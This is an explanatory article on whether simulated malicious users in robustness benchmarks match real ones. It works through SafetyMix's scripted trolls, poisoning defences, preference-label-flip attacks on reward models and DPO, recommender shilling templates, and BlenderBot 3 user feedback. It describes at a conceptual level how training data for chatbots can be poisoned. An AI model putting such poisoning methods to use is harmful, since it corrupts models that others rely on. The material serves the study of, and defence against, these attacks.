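# Do the simulated attackers in robustness benchmarks behave like real ones?

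## What are simulated attackers, and what would it mean for them to predict real ones?

A simulated attacker is an artificial malicious participant that researchers add to a test to see how well a system copes with abuse. For example, a company might retrain a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. Some users will lie, for fun or for a purpose. The company wants to know before launch how much harm they can do, but it has no real liars to test with, so it simulates them. Half of the simulated users rate every reply correctly, and the other half give wrong ratings by a rule set in advance. The company then trains the chatbot on the mixture, perhaps with a filter meant to remove the liars, and counts the finished model's mistakes. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, a public benchmark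 of roughly this kind in which users mark messages as safe or unsafe.

The artificial liars are a simulated adversary population, which is a set of malicious participants with fixed types and fixed shares. The attacker mix is each type's share of the whole population, including honest users, so here it is half and half. Each liar is a scripted attacker, which behaves the same way whatever filter the makers use. An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence. For example, someone might notice that the chatbot ignores people who lie all the time, and start mixing in honest ratings for cover.

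Label flipping means giving the opposite of the correct label, either always or with a set probability. Label noise can look similar in a dataset, but it is unintentional, as when a tired user hits the wrong button. Random mistakes are scattered across the data and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can place every false rating where it does damage.

Label flipping is one kind of poisoning, which means corrupting the data or updates from which a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "label flipping" only when the attacker can change the training labels and nothing else. Poisoning can also occur in federated learning, where many participants compute updates on their own devices or servers and a central server combines them into one model. A malicious participant can corrupt an update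 directly, without changing the labels. Evasion happens after training, when an attacker shapes an input so that the model or filter handles it wrongly, as spammers do when they misspell a telltale word.

The threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, determines which of these attacks are worth testing. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) separates what an attacker can observe from what an attacker can alter. A threat model for the chatbot might describe a person who wants it to insult people, knows that ratings are used in training but not how the filter works, and can open ten accounts but not ten thousand. If that person had the filter's source code, a different set of attacks would become possible.

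### Three things a benchmark might predict

External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it. For a benchmark of scripted attackers, this can mean several things, and a benchmark can be valid in one sense but not another. A researcher who studies trolls may want to know whether real people flip labels at all, how often, and on which topics. A company's managers may care only about how much damage to expect. An engineer choosing one of five filters needs neither forecast, as long as the filter that does best in the test also does best after launch.

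A benchmark can rank filters correctly, predict damage accurately or simulate attackers realistically, and still fail at one of the other two. If real liars are a tenth as common as simulated ones, the benchmark will greatly overestimate the damage, but the filter it ranks best may still be the best in practice. Scripted attackers that behave unlike any real person may cause about the right number of errors by luck. Even an accurate simulation of last year's trolls will predict the damage badly if this year's trolls have read about the filter.

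### The score, the worst case and the real damage

Most benchmark scores are weighted averages. Write d for a defence and a for a type of attacker, counting honest users as one more type whose attack consists of doing nothing. The score of defence d is then

S(d) = Σ p(a) × L(d, a)

where p(a) is the share of type a in the simulated population, L(d, a) is the loss, meaning the damage when defence d meets type a, and Σ is an instruction to add up the products over all the types. The shares sum to 1.

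Security engineers often prefer to look at the worst case:

W(d) = max L(d, a), over all a in A

Here A is the set of attacks the threat model allows, and "max" gives the largest loss any of them causes. The formula doesn't weight attacks by their shares, because one successful attacker may be enough.

The score can never exceed the worst case, provided that the threat model allows every scripted type. Each L(d, a) in the sum is at most W(d), since W(d) is the maximum. Put W(d) in place of each of them and the sum can only grow, and because the shares add up to 1 the new sum is exactly W(d):

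S(d) = Σ p(a) × L(d, a) ≤ Σ p(a) × W(d) = W(d)

A benchmark score averages the damage done by the types in a population, so it is a lower bound on the damage done by the worst type. The two are equal only if every type present does the maximum damage, which is unlikely when half the population is honest. The worst case can therefore be terrible even when the score is low.

Real attackers, unlike scripted ones, can pick a after seeing d. Let q(a | d) be the share of real users who do a once defence d is in place. The real damage is

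R(d) = Σ q(a | d) × L(d, a)

with the sum now running over everything that real people do. If all of them were hostile, fully informed and bent on the greatest possible harm, R(d) would equal W(d). They are not. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, examined deployed systems with millions of users, with full access to their workings. They found that attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt even when they know every component, and they judged crude attacks more probable than sophisticated ones. Real damage therefore usually has room to fall below the worst case. Nothing ties it to the score, which it may overshoot or undershoot. Nor is W(d) itself a firm ceiling, because real people may do something that the threat model left out.

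In an example with invented numbers, a filter's loss is the number of mistakes it makes per 100 ratings, where a mistake is either keeping a false rating or discarding an honest one. The filter "Drop" removes every user who disagrees with the current model on more than half of the replies. The filter "Cross-check" keeps a rating only if other users agree with it. The benchmark contains equal numbers of honest users and flippers. It leaves out the patient liar, who lies on 40 of every 100 replies and rates the rest honestly.

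| | Drop | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an honest user | 4 | 6 |
| Loss from a flipper | 10 | 20 |
| Loss from a patient liar | 40 | 22 |
| Benchmark score (half honest, half flippers) | 7 | 13 |
| Worst case, if the threat model allows all three | 40 | 22 |
| Real damage with 95% honest users, 5% flippers | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Real damage with half honest users, half patient liars | 22 | 14 |

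Drop wins the benchmark. It also wins in a deployment where only one user in twenty is a flipper, and its loss there is lower than in the benchmark, so the benchmark overestimated the damage but ranked the filters correctly. Now suppose that half the users are still hostile, as in the benchmark, but they work out how the filters operate and become patient liars. Drop's loss triples to 22, and Cross-check would have been the better choice. The benchmark predicted Cross-check's loss fairly well (13 in the benchmark, 14 in this deployment), although no real attacker behaved like a scripted one. The better choice also depends on how many users are hostile. If all attackers are patient liars, Drop remains the better filter until they make up a tenth of the users.

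The formula for S(d) treats each attacker's harm as separate from everyone else's. This is about right for evasion, where each message either gets past the filter or doesn't. But poisoners all act on one shared model, and twenty false ratings on a single topic may do far more harm than twenty scattered ones. For poisoning, it is safer to let a stand for a whole population, such as "half honest, half flippers", and p(a) for the weight that the benchmark's makers give that population. The inequality still holds, because it needs only that the weights add up to 1.

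### Three sources of error

The gap between real damage and the score splits into three parts. Let q₀(a) be the share of real users who would do a if they knew nothing about the defence. Then R(d) − S(d) is the sum of these amounts:

- wrong behaviours: Σ q₀(a) × L(d, a), over the attacks that the benchmark leaves out
- wrong shares: Σ [q₀(a) − p(a)] × L(d, a), over the attacks that it includes
- no response to the defence: Σ [q(a | d) − q₀(a)] × L(d, a), over all attacks

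Their sum is R(d) − S(d), because the q₀ terms cancel. The split is imperfect, since people who do something unscripted are missing from the scripted types, so wrong behaviours also affect the shares. In the invented example, the 5% deployment differs from the benchmark only in its shares, which reduces Drop's loss by 2.7. The switch to patient liars changes only the response and increases the loss by 15.

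A simulated attacker can lie as often as a real one and still behave differently. For example, the simulated attacker might flip ratings at random while the real one picks the most damaging ratings to flip. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022), carefully chosen flips caused more errors than random ones on most of the real datasets tested.

Assuming the wrong hostile share of the data can push a benchmark's score in either direction. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research on poisoning tends to assume attackers control an unrealistically large part of the training data. Assuming too large a share overstates the expected damage and can also favour an overly strict filter that discards good ratings from honest users.

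The missing response is harder to fix, because even a long and accurate list of fixed types does not include it. Evtimov and colleagues point out that a high benchmark score corresponds to a static threat model, in which the attacker's capabilities never change, and that attackers who knew the defence have repeatedly beaten defences with high scores. Attackers' responses usually increase the damage, but they can also reduce it, because some attackers will see a good defence and decide that the attack is not worth the effort. Nearly all the evidence on whether simulated attackers predict real ones concerns at least one of these three errors.

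### Where the modelled adversary came from

Computer scientists were testing classifiers against simulated attackers long before anyone could manipulate chatbot ratings. Vassilev and colleagues trace early work on attacks of this kind to Kearns and Li in 1988, and then to research on spam filters in 2004. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. They objected that ordinary machine learning treats the data as independent of the classifier, whereas spammers rewrite their messages in response to the filter. Methods that allow for data drifting over time do not solve this, because they don't account for drift that the filter itself causes.

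In Dalvi and colleagues' model, each change the Adversary makes to a message has a cost, and each spam message that gets through earns a reward, set at 20 units in the experiments. The Adversary knows the filter completely and searches for the lowest-cost set of changes that will make the filter label a spam message "not spam". If that set costs more than the reward, the Adversary leaves the message unchanged. The target was naive Bayes, a simple and then very common filter that adds up the evidence from each word.

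The dataset contained 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The plain filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the Adversary could add words at one unit each. A second filter, which calculated the Adversary's best move and adjusted for it, missed 93 under the same attack. When the Adversary could only swap words for synonyms, the plain filter missed 408 and the second filter missed 164.

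The recovery from 481 to 93 is large, but the second filter faced exactly the opponent it was designed to face. Dalvi and colleagues called the assumption that the opponent plays optimally "highly unrealistic", and expected real adversaries often to act suboptimally. When they let the two sides take turns for a number of rounds, the results never settled. Words that helped the spammer in one round became suspicious in the next, dropped out of use, and then became helpful again. The filter's performance therefore swung between two values, and a benchmark that stopped after one round would have recorded only one of them.

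A few years later, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, studied an adversary who controls part of the training data for a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. They showed that this adversary can subvert the learning, and proposed a correction that makes the method more robust. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), their experiments used both random label flips and flips that the adversary chose.

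In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli turned these separate exercises into a general procedure. The designer of a classifier writes down the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability, derives the best attack from them, and generates test data in which a stated share of the samples comes from that attack. They called this a what-if analysis, and argued that designers should work through the plausible attacks before launch because nobody can foresee how many attacks of which kinds a system will meet. This is a more modest aim than prediction, but many later benchmarks use the method and their readers treat the scores as forecasts.

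Their own examples show that the best classifier setting can depend on the attacker mix. They compared two settings of the same classifier in a system that detects intrusions into a computer network. The first was slightly better on clean data, but it fell behind the second once malicious samples made up about 1% of the training data. The second barely got worse until that share passed 30%. The right choice therefore depends on whether a real attacker can control 1% of the training data, which no simulation can determine.

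Another example from Biggio and colleagues errs towards too strong an attacker. A login system that checks both face and fingerprint was set to wrongly accept one impostor in a thousand. They then simulated an impostor with a perfect copy of the user's fingerprint by giving the impostor the genuine user's matching score, and the rate rose to about 70%. They did not make a fake finger, and they conceded that their assumption "may be too pessimistic". The 70% is a sound estimate of how often a flawless forgery would succeed, but a poor estimate of how often real forgers get in.

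## How does a benchmark script its malicious users?

SafetyMix is a what-if analysis of the kind Biggio and colleagues proposed. Ju and colleagues, a team at Meta, released it in August 2022 to test which training methods still work when a chatbot learns from its users, many of whom are trolls. The simulated users submit short messages and label them safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. The classifier's error on a clean test set measures how well the training method works despite the trolls.

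### Real messages, invented trolls

The messages come from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers wrote for *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), and about a tenth of them are unsafe. Half the pool is "standard" and half is "adversarial", meaning that the workers were trying to fool a classifier, for example with an insult that contains no swear words. They worked in rounds, and between rounds the classifier trained on the attacks so far. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. The adversarial messages came from people adapting to a defence, but SafetyMix replays them as fixed text to new classifiers that nobody is trying to beat.

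A program invents the users and their lies. It assigns each user a type and about ten of the messages. The crowdworkers' own labels count as the truth, and a user's type determines how often the user contradicts them.

| User type | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Standard, safe and unsafe | All correct |
| Troll | Standard, safe and unsafe | 80% flipped |
| Master troll | Adversarial, safe and unsafe | 80% flipped |
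| Lazy troll | Standard, safe and unsafe | 80% random |
| Safe troll | Standard and adversarial, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Standard and adversarial, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Adversarial, unsafe only | Always "safe" |

Ju and colleagues write each type's labelling habits as a transition matrix, a grid of probabilities with a column for each true class and a row for each label the user might give. This is the matrix of an ordinary troll:

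| | Message is safe | Message is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| User marks it "safe" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| User marks it "unsafe" | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A helper's matrix has 1s on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and 0s elsewhere. A safe troll's matrix has 1s in both cells of the top row. The lazy troll's random labels are right half the time, so only 40% of its labels overall are wrong, and these amount to label noise.

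The matrix bases the chance of a lie only on whether the message is safe, so it can't represent a troll who lies only about one ethnic group, behaves well for a week before starting to lie, or agrees with other trolls on a target.

Each run uses 200 messages for training and 24 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training). At ten messages per user, that makes about twenty users. Half are helpers and half are trolls, and no run mixes types of troll. With ordinary trolls, about 40% of the training labels are false. Ju and colleagues kept the runs this small because the task would otherwise have been too easy. The test set has 900 safe and 100 unsafe messages, and the score gives both classes equal weight.

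### The defences, step by step

Standard training trusts everyone. Most of the defences begin by cross-checking the labels. The program splits the training messages into several parts, sets one part aside, trains a model on the others and has it predict the labels of the part it has not seen. Once it has done this for every part, it has a prediction to compare with each user's label. The model doing the checking has itself learned from the trolls, so a disagreement is only weak evidence of a lie. The defences differ in how they act on it:

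- Example removal deletes every message on which the model and the user disagree. A variant keeps the message and flips its label.
- User removal works out the share of disagreements for each user and, if it exceeds a threshold, deletes everything that user contributed.
- User-plus-example removal deletes the users above the threshold and then the disputed messages of everyone else. The second step catches some of the remaining lies, so the threshold can be more lenient.
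- The soft user score, which Ju and colleagues call PURR, deletes single messages but judges each one partly by what else the user has done.

The soft user score of a message x is

score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g(the user's other messages)

with f(x) = y × p + (1 − y) × (1 − p).

Here y is the user's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and p is the model's estimated probability that the message is unsafe, so f(x) is the probability the model gives to the user's label. g is the average of f over the user's other messages, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message itself counts. The program deletes messages that score below a threshold.

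Suppose two users mark the same message "safe" and the model assigns a 70% probability that it is unsafe, so f(x) is 0.3. With α at 0.5, the one whose other labels average 0.8 gets a score of 0.55 for this message, and the one whose other labels average 0.2 gets 0.25. If the threshold is 0.5, only the first user's label is kept.

Soft bootstrapping, an older method, keeps every example but replaces each user's label during training with a blend of that label and the model's current prediction. If the label counts for 80% of the blend, and a user marks a message as "safe" when the model predicts a 90% probability that it is unsafe, the model trains towards an 18% probability of "unsafe" instead of zero. This slightly weakens the effect of a lie, but it also weakens the effect of an honest label that conflicts with the model's prediction.

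### Which defence wins

Ju and colleagues report these error rates, in per cent, averaged over ten runs (five for soft bootstrapping and the soft user score):

| Defence | Helpers only | Troll | Gaslight | Master | Lazy | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect removal | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Standard training | 4 | 31 | 21 | 29 | 16 | 21 | 22 |
| Example flipping | 6 | 23 | 29 | 20 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
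| Example removal | 5 | 19 | 31 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 21 |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4 | 24 | 21 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| User removal | 6 | 23 | 38 | 23 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| User-plus-example removal | 5 | 12 | 28 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Soft user score | 4 | 15 | 30 | 14 | 9 | 17 | 21 |

Of the defences a company could use, user-plus-example removal is the best or joint best against five of the six troll types. Against ordinary trolls, it cuts the error from 31% to 12%. Perfect removal, which requires the program's record of which labels it falsified, cuts the error to 8%. This is still higher than the 4% with helpers only, because removal leaves the classifier less data to learn from.

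Against ordinary trolls, user removal alone has an error rate of 23%, compared with 19% for example removal. A troll who lies 80% of the time also supplies some correct labels, and user removal discards those too. When all users are helpers, user-plus-example removal has an error rate of 5%, compared with 4% for standard training, because it deletes some honest labels.

Against gaslight trolls, the three user-based methods have errors of 28% to 38%, worse than the 21% for standard training. Ju and colleagues suggest that the combination of difficult messages and one-sided labels may be part of the reason, as the training data contain no messages of this kind with the right label. But that doesn't explain everything, because user removal deleted 63% of the trolls' false labels and no honest ones, yet the resulting classifier was much worse than one trained with no filter. The exact size of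 that gap is uncertain, since the results have no margins of error and each run had about twenty users.

Ju and colleagues conclude that a defence should consider a user's whole record, because trolls tend to be repeat offenders. SafetyMix builds in this pattern by making every troll follow the same rule from the first message to the last. If each false label came from a different account, a user's record would be far less informative. The benchmark can show that user-based methods exploit consistency when it exists, but finding out whether real trolls are that consistent requires deployment data, on which Ju and colleagues ran a separate check.

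The choice of defence also depends on how much weight each troll type gets. Take user-plus-example removal, with errors of 12% against ordinary trolls and 28% against gaslight trolls, and soft bootstrapping, with 24% and 21%. If the gaslight result has weight w and the ordinary result has weight 1 − w, the averages are

- user-plus-example removal: 12 × (1 − w) + 28 × w = 12 + 16w
- soft bootstrapping: 24 × (1 − w) + 21 × w = 24 − 3w

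At equal weights, user-plus-example removal does better than soft bootstrapping, 20% to 22.5%. Soft bootstrapping is better once the gaslight case carries more than 12/19 of the weight, or about 63%. Above about 73%, a company would also do better with standard training, which uses no filter, than with user-plus-example removal.

This calculation averages the results of two separate experiments and does not simulate a population that mixes ordinary and gaslight trolls. In a mixed population, the cross-checking model would learn from both kinds of lie at once, and its errors could be higher or lower than the average. The weight w is best read as the probability that the chatbot will encounter one population rather than the other.

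Soft bootstrapping and user-plus-example removal have the same highest error, 28%, which soft bootstrapping reaches against master trolls. But when all six troll types are weighted equally, their average errors are 21% and 13% respectively. SafetyMix contains no information about whether the highest or the average error better suits a real chatbot, and it compares the defences at only one flip rate and one attacker mix.

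### Spammers in crowdsourcing

Researchers who pay crowds to label data have a similar problem, although their bad users mostly want money for little work. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, started from about 250,000 real comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. They then added three kinds of artificial workers: some chose at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some gave inverted or misleading answers. In a fourth test they added all three kinds in equal numbers. They raised the artificial workers' share of the crowd in steps from 0% to 44.4%.

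The test compared methods for turning the judgements into a ranking by age. With artificial spammers added, methods that estimate each worker's reliability stayed the most accurate, while methods that trust all workers equally lost much of their accuracy. Without the spammers, the methods were almost equally accurate. The simplest ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly and the best 79.21%. Most of the measured advantage therefore depends on the artificial spammers. Reliability estimates could still help with a real crowd, because the original data already excluded workers who failed easy test questions.

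The number of spammers can also change how the methods rank. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) took an existing crowd-labeled dataset and randomized all the labels from 0% to 50% of the annotators. When few annotators had random labels, an established method from 1979 generally did better. It estimates how often each person confuses each pair of classes. When more did, the newer models, which borrow from the statistics of school tests, overtook it. Wullschleger and colleagues call these annotators adversarial, but where the labels are random, the test measures resistance to noise.

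### Flipped preferences in reward-model training

Developers often train chatbots on preference pairs, in which a person has picked the better of two replies. A reward model learns from these pairs to score new replies, and the chatbot then learns to produce replies that score well. The usual robustness test swaps the preferred and rejected replies in a fixed share of pairs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, for instance, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained on 40,000 pairs with noise rates from 10% to 40%.

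*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses mathematics close to SafetyMix's. It describes false labels with two probabilities, one for each direction of error, which is equivalent to using a transition matrix. It also proves that putting the two replies in random order merges the two probabilities into one, so an annotator who always picks the first reply looks the same as one who picks at random. In SafetyMix, a safe troll can still be distinguished from a random annotator, because "safe" and "unsafe" are not interchangeable.

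Most of these tests model careless annotators rather than hostile ones, and they treat every pair as equally likely to flip. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticises this assumption and estimates a separate probability for each pair from features such as the lengths of the replies. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped 30% of the pairs and found that the effect depended heavily on which ones were chosen. Swapping the clearest pairs left the reward model's signal largely intact, while swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it.

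Changing the script can also make a useful defence harmful. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested methods based on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. One script flipped pairs at random and the other made flips depend on length. When flips depended on length and at least 20% of pairs were flipped, a method designed to withstand noise did worse than the version with no protection.

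Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, specify less of the attack in advance. Their attacker can flip the labels of any pairs, up to a total of K. For a simple class of models, they can calculate before training how far each possible flip would push the learning process. One of their defences deletes the K pairs with the largest potential effect, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. Under their assumptions, this limits how far the attacked model can stray from a clean one, whichever pairs the attacker picks. The defence can discard good data, since the pairs with the largest potential effect may be correctly labelled. The defender also has to know an upper limit on K.

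### Fake raters in recommender systems

Attackers of recommender systems create accounts that rate products to promote or bury one of them, a practice known as shilling. Researchers simulate these accounts with standard templates. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) divides a fake profile into a target item to promote or bury, selected items that determine the type of attack, and randomly chosen filler items that make the account look ordinary. The experimenter sets the number of fake profiles and the number of ratings in each.

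A fake account that promotes a film gives it the top rating and rates other films, called filler, according to a template. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) lists a "random" attack, which draws the filler ratings from a bell curve around the average rating across the whole system, and a "bandwagon" attack, which also gives top ratings to a set of popular films so that the account resembles those of many real users. *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) defines an "average" attack as one that gives each filler film that film's own average rating.

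These templates differ in what the attacker has to know. An attacker needs one number for the random attack and a number for every filler film for the average attack. For a "segment" attack, the attacker needs to know the items' categories. The templates therefore contain a rough threat model and let researchers compare detection methods on the same attacks. They also give all the accounts in an attack a common statistical pattern, which a detector can learn to spot even if real attackers' accounts don't share it.

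### Why researchers write scripts

Benchmarks script their malicious users mainly so that they have a record of who is malicious. Measuring how many trolls a filter catches requires knowing who the trolls are, and real trolls seldom identify themselves. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, looked for public datasets that kept known spammers' answers alongside other people's. They considered 22 and could use two. Most datasets include no information about spammers, and when the researchers asked other teams for unfiltered data, they found that spammers' answers had often been lost. Even in those two datasets, the "known" spammers were people whom someone else had classified as spammers, perhaps wrongly.

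*NUTMEG* (2025) is a method for separating spam from honest disagreement. Testing it requires each annotator's true opinion, which no real dataset contains. *NUTMEG* therefore simulated 150 annotators, assigned 80% of them to a majority and 20% to a minority with different views on some questions, and gave each annotator a probability of ignoring their group's views. The method's estimates could then be compared with the assigned opinions.

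Scripts also give the experimenter control. Shejole and colleagues gave each artificial spammer the same expected number of comparisons as a real worker, so that any difference in the results would come from the spammers' behaviour and not their volume. But people who spam for money have a reason to rush through as many tasks as they can, and the control removes that difference from the test. Scripted attacks are easy to repeat, too. They generated the spammers from ten different random starting points and averaged the results, which nobody can do with a single real attack.

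Simulation is also attractive because it needs no live users and exposes nobody to harm. Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, studied a search engine that learns from clicks and has no central server. They simulated both the attackers and the honest users' clicks. In one test, 20 of the 100 participants sent corrupted updates throughout. After 30,000 searches under a simple flipping attack, the honest participants' search results scored 0.09 for quality instead of 0.42, where a perfect ranking scores 1.

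A script can help the defence as well as the experimenter. In the same experiments, Gregoriadis and colleagues tested some rival defences that need to know what share of participants is malicious, and gave them the true figure. They acknowledged that this was an advantage, and their own method does not need the figure. An operator using one of those rival defences would have to guess it.

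## Did the scripted trolls resemble the users of a deployed chatbot?

The best chance to compare SafetyMix's trolls with real people came from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. It could search the internet and remember earlier chats, and Meta planned to use feedback from users to improve it. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, and they could pick a reason for a thumbs down, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical". All four of SafetyMix's makers worked on the chatbot and soon had to deal with real trolls.

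According to Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users had to be over 18 and promise not to provoke the chatbot into offensive statements on purpose. Within days Meta had 70,000 conversations, and a quarter of the participants had given feedback. The announcement also stated that methods which learn to trust some users more than others work better than standard training. The evidence was the SafetyMix benchmark and one small check on real conversations.

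### SafetyMix's own check

Ju and colleagues released SafetyMix on the day BlenderBot 3 launched, so they had to run their check on earlier conversations. They used 527 messages from 81 conversations with a deployed chatbot to compare two ways of picking out bad messages. One judged each message alone, while the other, the soft user score, also considered the user's other messages. The soft user score did better, and they describe the results as similar to those on the benchmark.

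This was a test of finding bad messages, which is a different task from finding false labels. The users had not labelled anything, so there were no lies to detect. Both methods relied on a ready-made safety classifier, which estimates the probability p that a message is unsafe. If every message counts as marked "safe", the soft user score becomes

score(x) = α × (1 − p) + (1 − α) × (average of 1 − p over the user's other messages)

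This measures how inoffensive a person's messages are. It can identify someone who is rude throughout a conversation, but a polite user who gives a thumbs down to every good reply would get an excellent score.

Ju and colleagues said the deployment data resembled their gaslight case, in which trolls submit only unsafe messages and mark them all "safe". But in that case on the benchmark, the soft user score detected false labels less well than the method that judged messages one at a time. Only 22% of the messages it flagged had false labels (its precision), compared with 29% for the other method, and it found only 7% of all the false labels (its recall), compared with 12%. Classifiers trained on the data cleaned by each method had almost the same error.

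The two detectors ranked in opposite orders in the deployment and in the scripted case that its makers thought most resembled the deployment. One possible reason is that the benchmark's checking model had learned from the trolls' own labels, while the ready-made classifier had not, and a user's other messages are more useful as evidence when the model judging them is reliable. The reversal could also be chance, since 81 conversations is a small sample. Comparing only two methods is also a weak test of a ranking, because random guessing would get the order right half the time.

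### Who counted as adversarial

In a much larger study from June 2023, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed 227,637 BlenderBot 3 conversations from the first three and a half months after launch, all from users who had agreed to share them. They reported that about 70% of participants held ordinary conversations and about 30% held adversarial or toxic ones. The adversarial or toxic share is somewhat lower than SafetyMix's half.

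But the 30% depends on a definition that the researchers call "relatively arbitrary". They counted a conversation as adversarial if the chatbot's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. The average conversation had 23 messages, and in any conversation shorter than 20, a single flagged message was enough. By their counts, 26% of conversations were adversarial at the 5% threshold, 42% at 2%, and 47% at 1%. A lower threshold also catches more long conversations, in which one message in thirty or forty may set off the classifier by accident.

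The share also depended on how people heard about the chatbot. Before the launch, Meta recruited users for a small trial through advertisements, and Xu and colleagues saw far fewer adversarial conversations in it. After the press coverage, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Facebook and Meta's chief executive. The mix of attackers changed while the software stayed broadly the same, so a benchmark with one fixed mix cannot match both periods.

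Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of about 13,000 messages and used the majority rating. In standard conversations, the crowdworkers rated 75% of the users' messages as good and 5% as inappropriate. In adversarial conversations, they rated 45% as good and 23% as inappropriate. Ratings of the chatbot's replies differed much less, with 85% rated good in standard conversations and 77% in adversarial ones.

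These figures are based on what people said to the chatbot, not on how they rated its replies. An ordinary SafetyMix troll, whose messages are like a helper's, would count as a standard user in the BlenderBot data, and someone who swore at the chatbot but rated its replies honestly would count as adversarial. Knowing that 30% of users were hostile is therefore little help in estimating how many gave false ratings.

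### Did the hostile users lie in their ratings?

Xu and colleagues could test this more directly, because they also sent the crowdworkers replies that users had already rated. In adversarial conversations, the crowdworkers judged 80.9% of the liked replies to be good, compared with 76.6% of the replies nobody had rated. For disliked replies the figure depended on the reason the user had given:

| User's reason for the dislike | Judged good, standard conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
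|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Other | 71.1% | 65.9% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that even in adversarial conversations "much of the feedback provided is genuine". If hostile users had been lying about the replies, good replies should have been unusually common among those they disliked. For three of the four reasons for disliking a reply, good replies were slightly rarer than in standard conversations. Xu and colleagues add that hostile users' likes were less reliable than other people's, and so were their complaints of inappropriate replies. The difference in complaints disappears when the cut-off for an adversarial conversation is 1% instead of 5%.

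Xu and colleagues did not compare these figures with SafetyMix's script, but a short calculation can. Let g be the share of rated replies that are good and f the probability that a rater gives the opposite of the correct rating. Then

good among liked = g(1 − f) / [g(1 − f) + (1 − g)f]

good among disliked = gf / [gf + (1 − g)(1 − f)]

SafetyMix's ordinary trolls flip 80% of their labels. Suppose they rated 1,000 replies and 766 of those were good, the same share as among the unrated replies. They would like 153 good replies and 187 bad ones, so only 45% of the replies they liked would be good. They would dislike 613 good replies and 47 bad ones, so 93% of the replies they disliked would be good.

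The average flip rate is 40% when an equal number of helpers is added, as in SafetyMix. The table compares both predictions with the real ratings. For disliked replies, the observed figures are averages across the four reasons, weighted by how often users gave each one.

| | Good among liked replies | Good among disliked replies |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, all raters are trolls | 45% | 93% |
| Predicted, half trolls and half helpers | 83% | 69% |
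| Observed, adversarial conversations | 81% | 45% |
| Observed, standard conversations | 92% | 50% |

Hostile users as a group were clearly not flipping 80% of their ratings, but the likes alone are not enough to rule out the half-and-half mix. Most replies are good, so even a population with many liars will mostly like good replies. The crowdworkers' averages also imply that only about 550 of the liked replies they judged came from adversarial conversations, so a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance.

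The dislikes are evidence against a half-troll mix. If half the raters had been trolls, about 69% of the disliked replies should have been good, but only 45% were. The figure is also 45% when the threshold for an adversarial conversation is 2% or 1%, so it does not depend on the threshold Xu and colleagues chose.

The calculation assumes that trolls and helpers give equal numbers of ratings, that the crowdworkers' majority verdict is correct, and that users rate a random selection of replies. The last assumption matters most, and it is false, because people choose what to rate and usually rate nothing. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) watched 40 people use the BlenderBot 3 interface and found that rating a reply meant interrupting the conversation, which people absorbed in a chat were less likely to do. In adversarial conversations,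 users rated about 3% of the replies.

Users were evidently more likely to rate bad replies than good ones. When likes and dislikes are combined in their actual proportions, about 62% of the rated replies in adversarial conversations were good, compared with 76.6% of the unrated ones. With g at 62%, the half-and-half mix predicts that 71% of liked replies and 52% of disliked ones will be good, whereas the observed figures were 81% and 45%. The dislikes are now weaker evidence against the mix, but the likes are evidence against it too. This correction is still crude, since trolls and honest users may pick different replies to rate.

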